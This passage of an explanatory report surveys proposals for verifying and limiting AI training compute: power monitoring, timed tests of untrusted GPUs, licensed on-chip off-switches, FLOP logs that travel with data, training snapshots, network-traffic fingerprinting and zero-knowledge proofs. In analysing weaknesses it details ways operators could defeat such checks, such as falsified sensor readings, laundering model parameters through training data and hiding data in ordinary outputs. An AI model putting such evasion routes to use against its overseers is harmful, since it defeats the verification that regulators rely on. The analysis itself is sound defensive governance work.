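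The experiment also used only two old GPUs, while a large training run uses tens of thousands of new ones. Its power readings came from the GPUs' own sensors through ordinary software, so a dishonest operator could falsify them. An independent check would need a meter outside the operator's control, such as Kimpson's sensor on a GPU's power supply, but nobody seems to have combined such a meter with the experiment's method yet.

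All the runs used 16-bit numbers, and the number format matters more on recent chips. A Rubin GPU is almost nine times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. If it draws similar power in both formats, the same energy use could correspond to 10^25 FLOP or nearly 9 × 10^25. The verifier would need to know the number format before converting energy into operations.

### The electricity meter as a check

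A data center's electricity meter is less precise than a sensor on each GPU, but the utility already reads it. Ansari rates power monitoring as ready to use now for rough detection. Power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modeling. Ansari found no published study of how often it would raise false alarms.

Power measurements are more useful for checking a developer's declared compute than for replacing the declaration. If a developer declared a third of its true compute, even a power-based estimate that was 41% too low would be almost twice the declared figure, and an inspector would have good reason to ask what the rest of the electricity was used for. But this check, like the comparison of a developer's two estimates, would miss a small misstatement.

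The developer can explain a large gap innocently, for example by saying that the chips spent the time answering users' questions. The inspector then has to examine the records of those jobs. But the developer has to make those records agree with another company's bill, which is harder than changing a single number.

### Timed tests of an untrusted chip

A power check still depends on a meter that the verifier trusts. Monfared and colleagues tried to do without trusted equipment at the site, and assumed that the operator might have modified both the host and the GPU. In their approach, the verifier sends the GPU a task from outside, checks the answer and measures how long it took. A GPU busy with other work takes longer. Each task contains fresh random numbers, so the operator cannot prepare the answers in advance.

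They tested four kinds of task:

- **Search:** The GPU looks for an input that produces a sufficiently small number when a hash function scrambles it. It has to try many inputs, which occupies its cores and memory.
- **Matrix multiplication:** The GPU multiplies large matrices on its tensor cores, the specialized circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI models.
- **Delay:** The GPU squares a large number about a million times. Each step needs the previous result, so extra cores do not shorten the chain.
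- **Memory:** The verifier stores a large block of random data in the GPU's memory and later requests a result that depends on it. If the operator has moved the block elsewhere to make room for a model, the answer arrives late.

The verifier can check a matrix product with far less computation than the GPU needs to produce it. Freivalds' algorithm multiplies the matrices by a random column of numbers instead of by each other. Each round has at most a 50% chance of missing a wrong answer, so the five rounds that Monfared and colleagues used would have at most a 1/32 chance, or about 3%.

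The search and delay tasks ran on a T4, a small data-center GPU, and the other two ran on an H100. On the T4, the search task took longer as the language model running beside it grew from 1.1 billion to 7 billion parameters. Larger models also slowed the matrix task on the H100.

The memory task gave the clearest result. With 60 GB of random data, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host's memory instead of the GPU's. A model with 72 billion parameters did not fit in the GPU's memory beside the data and pushed part of the data out, which was detectable from the delay.

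Search times are much harder to interpret because they depend on chance. They follow an exponential distribution, so even an idle GPU takes more than twice its average time in about 14% of searches (e^−2 ≈ 0.14). One slow answer is therefore weak evidence that the GPU is busy, and the verifier has to collect many. Times for the delay task vary far less because the number of steps is fixed.

In ten-minute tests with a language model running, continuous tasks noticeably increased power use, and the search and delay tasks slowed the model. The memory task ran at random intervals of up to two minutes and had almost no effect on power or speed, but it permanently occupied 60 GB, three-quarters of the memory on a standard 80 GB H100. Few developers could spare that much during training.

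The memory task would therefore be better suited to a treaty in which states promise to leave certain chips idle. An idle chip has memory to spare, and the operator would have to remove the random data to run a large model. To enforce a compute threshold, a verifier needs to know how many operations took place, which none of the four tasks measures. The experiments also ran the tasks alongside models that were answering prompts, so they don't show how well the tasks would detect training.

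The tasks also don't identify a particular chip. Monfared and colleagues can recognize a GPU's model from tiny rounding differences in its arithmetic, but two H100s would look the same, so a verifier would need another way to tell them apart.

Monfared and colleagues "make no claim of full adversarial resistance" and describe their measurements as rough indicators of use, not proofs. They did not set a cutoff between normal and suspicious response times, so they give no rates for false alarms or missed cases.

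Those rates would matter a great deal in a large data center. If the verifier tested each GPU's memory at random intervals of up to two minutes, it would run about 1,440 tests a day per GPU, or about 42 million across 29,000 GPUs. If only one honest answer in 100,000 were suspiciously slow, the verifier would have about 420 false alarms a day. It could reduce them by testing a random sample of chips, or by responding only when many chips slowed down together, as they probably would during a large training run.

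## A countdown allowance built into the chip

A chip could contain a limit on what it does next, whereas power readings and timed tests can at best show what it has already done. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes the design that Ansari compared with other meters, in which a chip contains thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block holds an allowance that runs down as the chip works, and part of the chip stops when the allowance reaches zero. This is probably the AI chip proposal closest to an inhaler's dose counter with a lock-out, although Petrie does not mention inhalers. The main difference is that someone outside can refill the allowance.

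### How a block gets its allowance

The allowance follows four rules:

- It is zero when the chip powers on.
- It rises by a stated amount when the block receives a valid license.
- It falls by one for each operation the block lets through.
- At zero, the block stops the part of the chip it controls.

Each block controls a simple but essential part of the chip, such as an addition circuit or a switch that routes data. If one block stops, the rest of the chip still runs, but the chip's results are wrong.

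Petrie chose this arrangement because a regulator cannot reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. Under these rules, such a chip stops when no new license arrives, so nobody has to reach it.

A license here is a short digital message that approves a certain amount of work. It comes from a licensor, which could be a national regulator or a group of governments. Renewal takes five steps:

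1. The block generates a random number, which engineers call a nonce.
2. The chip collects the numbers from its blocks, and the owner sends them to the licensor.
3. If the licensor approves, it signs a license for each number with its private key and sends the licenses back.
4. The block checks the signature and confirms that the license matches its own number.
5. If both checks succeed, the block adds the approved amount to its allowance.

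Signing a license requires the private key. The chip contains only the matching public key, which can check signatures but not make them, so an owner who examined every circuit still could not produce a license.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing a license. If a license contained only the instruction "add one day of work", the owner could save it and enter it every day. The block accepts only a license for its current number, and it generates a new number for the next renewal. These numbers are very unlikely to repeat. If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each renewed every block twice a day for five years, the licensor would issue about 3.65 × 10^13 licenses. A 128-bit number has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so the chance that a new number matches any earlier one is about 10^−25.

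### The cost of 10,000 blocks

Checking the signature takes up most of a block. Petrie cites a published circuit that does it with fewer than 9,000 logic gates, or about 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and puts the whole block at less than 40,000. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ (80 × 10^9) = 0.5%

of them. Ansari thinks this budget is tight once designers add the protections found in smartcards and payment terminals. Some of those protections keep secrets from leaking, which matters less here because Petrie's main design stores no secret on the chip. Others guard against deliberately induced errors, and the blocks would need them. But even blocks four times as large would take up only 2% of the chip, so space alone is unlikely to rule out the design. Fitting thousands of blocks into a chip's layout may be harder, as Petrie acknowledges.

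### Why so many blocks

A defender in computer security usually has to stop every attack, while the attacker needs only one to succeed. Thousands of independent blocks reverse this, because the attacker has to defeat most of them without damaging the circuits beside them. Suppose an attacker could safely defeat a block 99.9% of the time and needed to defeat 5,000. The chance of ending up with a working chip would be

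0.999^5,000 ≈ 0.7%

and the attacker would have to start again with the next chip.

This arithmetic fails if all the blocks share a flaw. One discovery could then defeat every block, much as Rebotix had to learn only once how to reset an EndoWrist's counter. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several designs in the same chip, including some that use no random numbers or no cryptography. In one such design, the block and the licensor share 10,000 secret bits, and each license reveals 50 of them. Because each license uses up part of the secret, Petrie would issue its licenses monthly rather than daily.

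The main opponent Petrie considers is a secret project outside government, with perhaps $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise, that wants to unlock more than 10,000 chips. That budget allows at most about $100,000 per chip. A harder case is a state that openly tries to unlock chips in its possession. It may have helped design or manufacture them and may know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography. Petrie would audit the final design and take apart a sample of finished chips to find changes made at the factory.

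### Offline licensing

The general idea predates the security blocks. The American research group RAND proposed it in 2024 as "offline licensing". O'Gara and colleagues explain that any such system needs a license, a meter, and a way to restrict the chip when the license runs out. The meter could track time, energy, arithmetic operations, or data moved to and from memory. The restriction could affect the whole chip or only one function, such as memory transfers.

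According to Ansari, RAND's version would cut an unlicensed GPU to 1% of its performance instead of stopping it. At that speed, the 29,000 chips in the earlier example would do the work of 290, and their 100-day training run would take about 27 years. The slowdown would prevent large training runs nearly as effectively as a lock-out, but the owner could probably still retrieve data and look for faults.

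The think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) also suggested that regulators could put new export rules into effect through a software update to chips with secure hardware.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version for chips already on sale. It counts clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, because every AI chip can track them. Each license is valid for one chip and a set number of cycles, and has its own serial number. The chip records this number so that the owner cannot use the license twice.

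Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version would take six, and that the H100 probably had the necessary security features. No chipmaker appears to have released such firmware. The firmware version depends on a few shared security features, which an attacker with expensive equipment might defeat. Petrie's security blocks are meant to address this weakness.

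### Intel's paid features

Intel has already sold some Xeon server processors with extra circuits that stayed off until the customer paid. It offered one-time activation and a pay-per-use service under the name On Demand. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the processor checks a license file before activating a feature and can issue a "meter certificate" that shows how much the customer has used the paid features.

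Ansari calls On Demand commercially viable, but Intel seems to have abandoned it. The company archived the supporting software on November 10, 2025, according to TechSpot. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that customers objected to paying again for circuits already inside processors they had bought. It also says it is doubtful that the program ever became popular.

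On Demand shows that a manufacturer can build these parts into commercial chips, but it is weak evidence that the parts would withstand tampering by a determined owner. Customers who didn't pay still had a working processor, so they had little reason to break the lock. The owner of an accelerator that stops without a license would have a much stronger reason.

### What the licenses record

A security block keeps no lifetime total, and switching off the chip erases its allowance, so an owner can't get around the limit by cutting the power. But an inspector who examined the chip afterward would learn nothing about its past use, whereas a mechanical dose counter would still show its last reading.

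The lasting record is the licensor's list of licenses. The total allowance on an owner's licenses is an upper limit on the work their chips have done, since the owner may have left some unused or lost some in a power cut. The random number does not identify the chip that generated it, so the licensor would need attestation or another check to know which chip received the allowance. An owner could secretly use licenses on undeclared chips, but those licenses would then be unavailable to the declared chips.

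The allowance is also not measured in FLOP. A block that routes data counts the data it routes, not the multiplications done elsewhere on the chip. Counting clock cycles doesn't measure FLOP either. Petrie's sample license from 2024 allows 10^15 cycles, which would last just under six days at two billion cycles a second. In that time, an H100 could do up to 4.9 × 10^20 FLOP with 16-bit numbers, or almost none if it were waiting for data.

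If each of the 29,000 chips received one such license, the cluster could do up to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilization it would do 5.7 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold of 10^25. To guarantee that the cluster stayed below the threshold, the licensor would have to assume the chips run at full speed and issue smaller licenses than most honest users need.

The sum of the licenses, like any other total, does not show what the work was for. Petrie suggests that future blocks could keep a signed log of the computations they let through, or accept licenses valid only for particular models, but has not designed either feature.

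### Unused allowance

Petrie's four rules set no maximum on the allowance a chip can hold, so an owner could build up a reserve. Suppose each chip receives enough allowance every day for 24 hours of work but is busy only half the time. After 100 days, it would hold enough for another 50 days of continuous work. If the licensor then refused all renewals, the 29,000 chips could still do about 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly five times the European threshold.

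Stockpiling is simpler in the firmware version, because the owner can save unused licenses as files. Petrie suggests that before issuing more licenses, the regulator demand attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones. With security blocks, a designer could limit the allowance to a few days' work. An inspector could also have the chips switched off and on again, which would erase any allowance they had accumulated.

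Smaller licenses reduce stockpiling, but the firmware version may not be able to use them. It records used licenses in permanent memory, which may have room for only tens or hundreds of entries. With room for 100, a chip that lasts five years could receive one license every 18 days, so refusing a new license could have no effect for more than two weeks. The security blocks avoid this limit by using random numbers, which do not require a permanent record of earlier licenses.

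### The wait for new chips

The security blocks have been proposed but not built, and Ansari rates hardware off-switches as no closer to use than on-chip meters. They too would spread only as owners replaced their existing chips.

Petrie proposes starting with firmware and introducing more secure hardware two to four years later. Both would use the same kind of license, so regulators could set up the approval process while engineers were still designing the hardware. The plan depends on owners installing the firmware update. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of easier access to future chips, but these incentives would have little influence on smugglers.

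Growth in chip production would make older chips without security blocks less important. Petrie cites Emberson and Owen's finding that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every ten months. At that pace, if every new chip had security blocks, older chips would provide only an eighth of the total after 30 months. The older chips could still be enough for a very large training run, so a treaty would need another way to monitor them.

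### Control of the keys

Anyone who stole the licensor's private key could issue unlimited licenses. The manufacturer wires the matching public key permanently into the blocks, so the licensor could not replace it on chips already in use. Petrie recommends different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage. Someone could also destroy every copy of the private key, which would permanently disable the chips. Keeping backups in several places reduces that risk but increases the risk of theft.

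Petrie also suggests that several parties sign each license. If three governments held one key each, the number of signatures required would determine both how hard theft was and who could stop the chips:

| Signatures required | Keys a thief would need | Refusals that would stop the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | All 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | Any 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | Any 1 |

Requiring all three signatures gives the best protection against theft, but it lets any one government shut down the others' chips. Requiring two of the three seems a better compromise, although two allies could act together against the third. According to Ansari, nobody has worked out such a system in detail, including what should happen when a signatory doesn't respond. Under Petrie's rules, silence has the same effect as refusal, so a diplomatic dispute or a failed office could stop chips without anyone deciding to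 stop them.

Ansari doubts that better engineering can overcome importing countries' objections to remote shutdown. Petrie's 2025 paper leaves open who would grant licenses. The 2024 paper argues against letting chipmakers decide, because they might approve a license to avoid bad publicity. It would still let them deliver licenses that a regulator had approved.

Supporters point to arms control as a precedent. CNAS researcher Tim Fist notes in an article on the think tank's website (2024) that treaties limiting underground nuclear tests rely on a network of seismometers. But seismometers can detect tests, not prevent them, so they are a better precedent for a meter than for an off-switch.

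The record of government access built into hardware is discouraging. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which would have let government agencies listen to encrypted calls once they had established their authority. O'Gara and colleagues write that concerns about privacy and technical weaknesses kept it from wide use. A license for computing work need not reveal anyone's data, but an owner would have to trust that the blocks did nothing else. Petrie acknowledges that even sending the random numbers out of an isolated data center could raise fears of leaks.

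The blogger struct (2024) compares the RAND and CNAS proposals to digital rights management, the locks that companies put on films and music. The comparison is fair in that both kinds of lock restrict the product's owner. But physically unlocking an accelerator frees only that one accelerator, whereas a film can be copied for everyone once its lock is broken.

### Wrongful shutdown

Having so many blocks makes tampering difficult, but it also creates more opportunities for failure. If one in a million of the example data center's 290 million blocks failed to renew its allowance on a given day, 290 blocks would stop and about 1% of the chips would produce wrong results. Petrie expects manufacturers to control such faults with the methods they already use for other circuits, but those methods would have to be extremely reliable.

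A lost connection to the licensor could stop every chip at once. Accelerators also run the models that answer users' questions, so a shutdown could interrupt services people depend on, just as a lock-out on a rescue inhaler could leave a patient without medicine. RAND's fallback, slowing chips to 1% of their normal speed, would leave those services almost useless.

Petrie would make licenses last for days and keep a backup route ready, such as a satellite link or a storage device that someone carries to the data center. Longer licenses give an honest operator more time to fix a fault, but they also let a dishonest one continue longer after the licensor refuses to renew.

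## Recording how much computation went into a model

A dose counter's limit applies to one inhaler, and Petrie's security blocks limit what one chip may do, but a compute threshold applies to a model. The chips that trained the model may also have worked on others, so adding up their totals measures the data center's computation rather than the model's.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two ways a developer could exploit this gap. The developer could claim that 80% of a data center's computation goes to answering users' questions when all of it goes to training, or it could report the stages of one training run as several unrelated runs. Accurate totals from every chip would not reveal either false report. Petrie and Aarne propose attaching the count to the data, so that each result a chip sends out comes with a record of the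 computation that produced it.

### A processor beside each accelerator

The proposal builds on FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), the design that Ansari compares with other meters. FlexHEG has a protective enclosure and a separate processor, called the guarantee processor, that signs statements about the accelerator's work.

The guarantee processor sits on the path data takes into and out of the accelerator so that it can track data between chips. It can read incoming data, add a record to outgoing data, and encrypt the data so that only approved guarantee processors can read it. Designing it requires little knowledge of the accelerator's internals, which helps if the chipmaker keeps them secret.

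The guarantee processor's position doesn't by itself provide a count of operations. Petrie and Aarne assume that the processor can count its own accelerator's operations from the performance counters, the instructions or the power use. The enclosure would make the counters harder to falsify, but it wouldn't make a power-based estimate more accurate. Any error in the local count would enter the records of every model the accelerator worked on.

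The regulator does not need to see the records themselves. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the guarantee processors could combine the records into a signed statement that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP, without giving the exact figure.

### How the log travels with the data

Each guarantee processor keeps a FLOP log, a list with one count for each source of computation. A source is normally one accelerator during one session, meaning the time since someone last switched it on. The procedure has four steps:

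1. The operator switches every accelerator off for long enough to clear its memory, then on again.
2. Each guarantee processor gives its accelerator a new session number and a count of zero, which rises as the accelerator works.
3. When an accelerator sends data to another, its guarantee processor puts the entire log in front of the data.
4. The receiving guarantee processor adds any sources that are missing from its own log. If a source is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

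The sum of the counts in the log is the total for the data that carries it.

Petrie and Aarne use a small example to explain why the log keeps the sources separate. Chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back:

| Event | With a single running total | With a count for each source |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A has 2,000 | A's log: A 2,000 |
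| A sends its result to B | B has 2,000 | B's log: A 2,000 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | B has 3,000 | B's log: A 2,000, B 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A adds 3,000 to its own 2,000 and gets 5,000 | A's log: A 2,000, B 1,000, total 3,000 |

The single total counts A's first 2,000 operations twice. In real training the error would grow quickly, because chips exchange results constantly. If two chips started with equal totals and each added the other's total to its own at every exchange, both totals would double each time and be about a thousand times too high after ten exchanges.

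Keeping the higher count works because a session's count can only rise. If an old copy of A's count reaches B late through a third chip, B keeps the higher number it already has.

The log is small. Each entry needs 16 bytes for the session number and 12 for the count, so entries for a million sources take up about 30 MB. The 29,000 chips in the earlier example would need less than 1 MB. A fast network card, which sends 800 gigabits a second, could transmit 30 MB in 0.3 milliseconds. Sending the log adds little when chips exchange gigabytes at a time, but it could be a burden if they send many short messages.

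A chip may also start sending a result before it has finished computing it. The guarantee processor would then add an allowance for the remaining operations to the log, and stop the transmission if the chip exceeded that allowance. This makes the count slightly too high, but the error does not build up as the data moves from chip to chip.

### Overcounts and missed work

The log records the most computation that could have influenced the data, which can be more than the amount that did. If an accelerator works on one project for a month and then sends a small file to another, the second project's log includes the whole month's count. In a data center where all the chips eventually exchange data, every log would approach the total for the site. Developers would have to restart chips between projects to keep the counts separate.

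For a regulator worried about understated training runs, overcounting is safer than undercounting, just as the FDA preferred overcounts on inhalers. An honest developer would sometimes have to explain a total that is too high. A count for each session would let the developer point to the sessions that belonged to other work, although the regulator would still need evidence for that claim.

The log would also treat distillation differently from European law, which exempts the parent model's training from the smaller model's total. In the earlier example, training took 10^26 FLOP for the parent and 2 × 10^24 for the smaller model. The parent's log would accompany the text the parent generates, so the smaller model's log would show at least 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP. A regulator applying the exemption would have to subtract the parent's sessions, while one who considers the exemption a loophole could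 use the full total.

Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that the log may miss some work. If a chip spends its time on failed attempts to generate training examples and never sends them anywhere, its count never reaches the model's log. That work counts under the European rules, so the log's total could be too low. A total for the whole data center would include this work, which is a good reason to keep both records.

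### Work hidden in outside data

A cluster needs data from outside, both to train models and to answer users. A developer could finish one run, save the model's parameters, and bring them back in without their log, disguised as training data. The count would then restart from zero. Petrie and Aarne compare this to money laundering.

To prevent this, the log would record the size and hash of each piece of outside data. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The developer could then justify the data in one of two ways.

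One option is an audit, in which an auditor inspects the training data, checks that people produced it, and signs the hash. The auditor could examine random samples and verify their sources. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 0.8 TB at 16 bits each. By the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, its training used about 15.6 trillion tokens, or perhaps 60 TB of text at four bytes a token. If the parameters of a model that size were hidden in the training data, they would make up a little over 1% of it, so about 230 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding some. But the auditor would have to recognize them, and text written by an undeclared model would be much harder to recognize than a file of parameters.

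The other is a delay. The auditor would only confirm that the hash has existed for at least a certain time, without needing to see the data. A public blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to rewrite, could provide the same evidence.

Suppose the guarantee processors stop every workload at 10^26 FLOP and accept outside data only after three months. A developer who wanted to reach 10^27 FLOP would have to divide the work into ten stages, which Petrie and Aarne estimate would take at least 30 months. Strictly, ten stages have only nine waits between them, so the total is 27 months plus the computing time. With 290,000 H100s at the utilization assumed earlier, each stage would take ten days, so the whole project would take about 30 months instead of a little over three.

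The rule would delay such a project but not prevent it. It also depends on the cap, since without one the developer could continue the first run. It would also inconvenience honest developers, who would have to wait three months to use new data unless an auditor had approved the data.

Users' questions cannot be delayed that long. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a delay of a few seconds might be enough to stop a developer from secretly combining two clusters that are training at the same time, because the chips in a training run have to exchange results very often. The guarantee processor could hold incoming data for a few seconds if it had enough memory. Small amounts of data could enter immediately and without explanation, as long as the log recorded their total.

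### Cost and missing parts

An existing FlexHEG prototype measures power at high resolution, but nobody appears to have built a guarantee processor that keeps the FLOP log. Petrie and Aarne outline a $10 million to $100 million program to develop a working system with four main projects:

| Project | Estimated work |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 person-years |
| Guarantee processor | 12–44 person-years |
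| Verified record of the operations performed | About 24 person-years |
| Automatic checks of that record | 14 person-years or more |

These add up to about 50 to 90 person-years, not including combining the parts and testing them in a data center. Calculating the FLOP behind a result should be one of the easier checks. Determining whether a developer used reinforcement learning, for example, would take more research.

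If the parts fit existing hardware easily, deployment could begin in two to four years. If chipmakers have to build them into new accelerators, Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing the designs would take one to four years and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. They aimed to have the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks unlikely.

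The quickest hardware option may be the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Data center operators can already replace some of these cards with another manufacturer's, and Amazon does so. But a card can record only the data that passes through it. In Nvidia's NVL72 rack, 72 accelerators also exchange data over direct links that bypass the cards. The enclosure would therefore probably have to surround the whole rack, and the rack would have to be logged as one source.

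The enclosure is hard to design. IBM and another company sell small security processors in enclosures with the highest rating under the relevant American standard, but an AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the protective wall. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably break into even the best current enclosures. Like Ansari, they consider tamper evidence sufficient for checking past work.

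Repairs would also be a problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) estimates, from Meta's records of training Llama 3, one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 hours of GPU use. At that rate, the 29,000 chips in the example would have about 14 failures a day. A technician may not have to open the enclosure for every failure, but after each opening an inspector has to be sure that the technician only made a repair. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting spare accelerators in each enclosure so that it can stay closed after a few failures.

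### Snapshots of a model in training

A developer could also keep records that let an inspector work out the total later. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) is the best-known early proposal of this kind. Software built into each accelerator would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's parameters from the chip's memory that an inspector can retrieve. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to explain how it produced those parameters. Regulators would also track the supply of chips so that nobody could collect a large number in secret.

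To save space, the chip can store only the snapshot's hash, while the developer keeps the full copy. The developer cannot later substitute another model, because its hash would not match.

Snapshots can be rare and still expose a long training run. If each chip saves one at random times, once a month on average, a 100-day run will leave about 3.3 on each chip. An inspector who examined a single chip would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one:

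1 − e^−3.3 ≈ 0.96

A snapshot shows that a model was in memory but not how many operations produced it. To determine that, an inspector needs the developer's training code and data, and reruns part of the training to check whether one snapshot leads to the next. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, uses the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for a method of proving which data produced a model. Once the regulator has confirmed the number of parameters (P) and the amount of data (D), it could estimate the training compute (C) from C ≈ 6 × P × D.

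An inspector can feasibly rerun only part of the training, so a dishonest developer might prepare false code or data that passes the partial check. Baker and colleagues list detecting such forgeries as an open research problem. Snapshots also depend on the chip's own software, which a state might compromise.

Such an inspection would reveal much more than a FLOP log does. The inspector, or a computer the inspector trusts, needs the model, its code and its training data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Manual audits might also take skilled engineers a long time. Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers could keep the records themselves and release them only after an incident, as with an aircraft's flight recorder, or after a delay that makes the secrets less valuable.

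Two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, are developing a version that needs no new hardware. In EQTY Lab's approach, processors sign a record of the software and data that a training job loads, using keys stored inside them. An auditor can check that the developer's detailed logs match the signed record. Petrie and Aarne think this could be secure enough for domestic regulation, where a large effort to defeat it would be hard to keep secret. The approach would not stop a developer from running other software that keeps no record.

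### Fingerprints of network traffic

Recording traffic at the edge of a data center avoids the need to trust anything inside the accelerators. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that all data entering or leaving has to pass through. The device hashes the data and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator has to keep the data or be able to reproduce it exactly.

The verifier can later choose some of the hashes and ask the operator to account for them. The operator then gives the matching data to a separate, isolated computer cluster, which reruns the declared job and compares the results. If the data is missing or has a different hash, the operator fails the check.

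The design does not require a processor that both parties trust. A passive splitter in the optical fiber sends the same light to the operator and the verifier, so the operator can confirm that the verifier receives only correct hashes. Both parties can inspect the splitter with a microscope, which is far easier than searching a modern chip for hidden circuits.

A verifier could derive a count of operations from these records, though they don't contain one. Once a rerun has confirmed the model and the text, the verifier can easily estimate the operations for that job at two FLOP per parameter for each token. The verifier could then compare the total for all declared jobs with what the chips could have done, and a large gap would suggest undeclared work.

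The device is meant to prevent the operator from getting the results of a secret training run out of the data center, but it cannot directly detect the run itself. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, the operator of a 200,000-GPU cluster could still hide about 40 megabits a second in its ordinary answers, enough to export a 1 TB model in under three days. Faked hardware failures could carry another 1,000 bits or so a day, but exporting the same model at that rate would take more than 20 million years.

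The larger leak exists because a rerun may not exactly match the original. Computers round the results of floating-point arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits and occasionally the next word the model produces. If the verifier has to tolerate such differences, the operator can use them to carry information. An exact rerun would remove most of the operator's freedom to do this.

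Power measurements could help detect secret training runs whose results never leave the site. In simulations from *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a site-wide power meter detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator had declared as inference but not otherwise disguised, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

So far, Cankaya and colleagues have tested their device only as a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built equipment that removes hidden signals from traffic at that speed, so the difference in speed is probably not a fundamental obstacle. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

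The design also assumes that all communication goes through the device. Someone would have to guard the building and check for other routes, such as radio signals or the power lines.

### A system for rival states

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya later combined these ideas into a plan for a treaty between rival states. Cankaya aims for equipment that inspectors could add to existing data centers within weeks or months, at less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. Records of network traffic would be the main evidence, and timed memory tests similar to those of Monfared and colleagues could supplement them.

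At least three small clusters inside the monitored data center would examine the evidence, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each would come from a different supply chain. They would release a result only if they agreed, so one compromised cluster could neither approve a false record nor send out the operator's secrets unnoticed. It could still block a result by disagreeing, but the disagreement would lead to an investigation.

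Cankaya considers a FLOP total too little evidence for an agreement of this kind. States might want to allow only approved models or ban certain uses of them, and they could learn almost nothing about either from a FLOP total. This is a good argument for detailed records in a broad treaty, but a much weaker one for the European threshold. That threshold is a number of FLOP, and a regulator who needs only a model's total has little reason to collect so much confidential data.

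Where a total is enough, a simpler log is also better because it takes much less data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that even a compact description of every task would take about 10 KB a second for each accelerator. For 100,000 accelerators, that is 1 GB a second, or 86 TB a day. A FLOP log with one entry for each accelerator would take about 3 MB.

Traffic records suit inference better than training, which is a drawback for a law about training compute. For inference, the monitored group can be a few hundred accelerators, since most of the communication stays inside it. For training, the group may have to include the whole cluster, or inspectors would have to record the much faster links between chips. Cankaya writes that it is still an open question whether they can do this cheaply and quickly.

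The plan is a working draft, and experts are invited to find its faults. Nobody has built the complete system, and Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a timed test over the network can tell one server's memory from another's. The parties also could not tell from a mismatch alone whether it came from cheating, a software error or a random fault in memory, so they would need to agree in advance how to investigate.

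### Exact reruns and proofs without disclosure

Research on exact reruns has made more progress. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that a verifier can reproduce the output of Nvidia hardware bit for bit without slowing the original job. The operator has to record details such as the type of chip, the exact parameters, how it divided the work among chips, and the number of requests it processed together. The method excludes one class of operations whose order can vary between runs.

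Cankaya demonstrated such a rerun on Qwen3 4B, a small language model, using software that imitates the accelerator's rounding, so the verifier doesn't need identical hardware. The software is not yet optimized for speed, and the demonstration covered only inference, so it doesn't show that a verifier could rerun a large training job the same way.

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the shared clusters. This cryptographic method lets the operator prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the private data. According to Cankaya, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 GPU to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens. Proving 3,000 randomly chosen jobs of that size would take about 28 days on one such GPU, or one day on 28 of them. If all the proofs succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that no more than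 0.1% of the declared jobs were false.

This is practical for a sample, but the largest models are far bigger. The proofs also use whole numbers, so they only approximate the accelerator's floating-point results. Nobody has yet worked out how to combine the proofs with an exact imitation of the accelerator's rounding.
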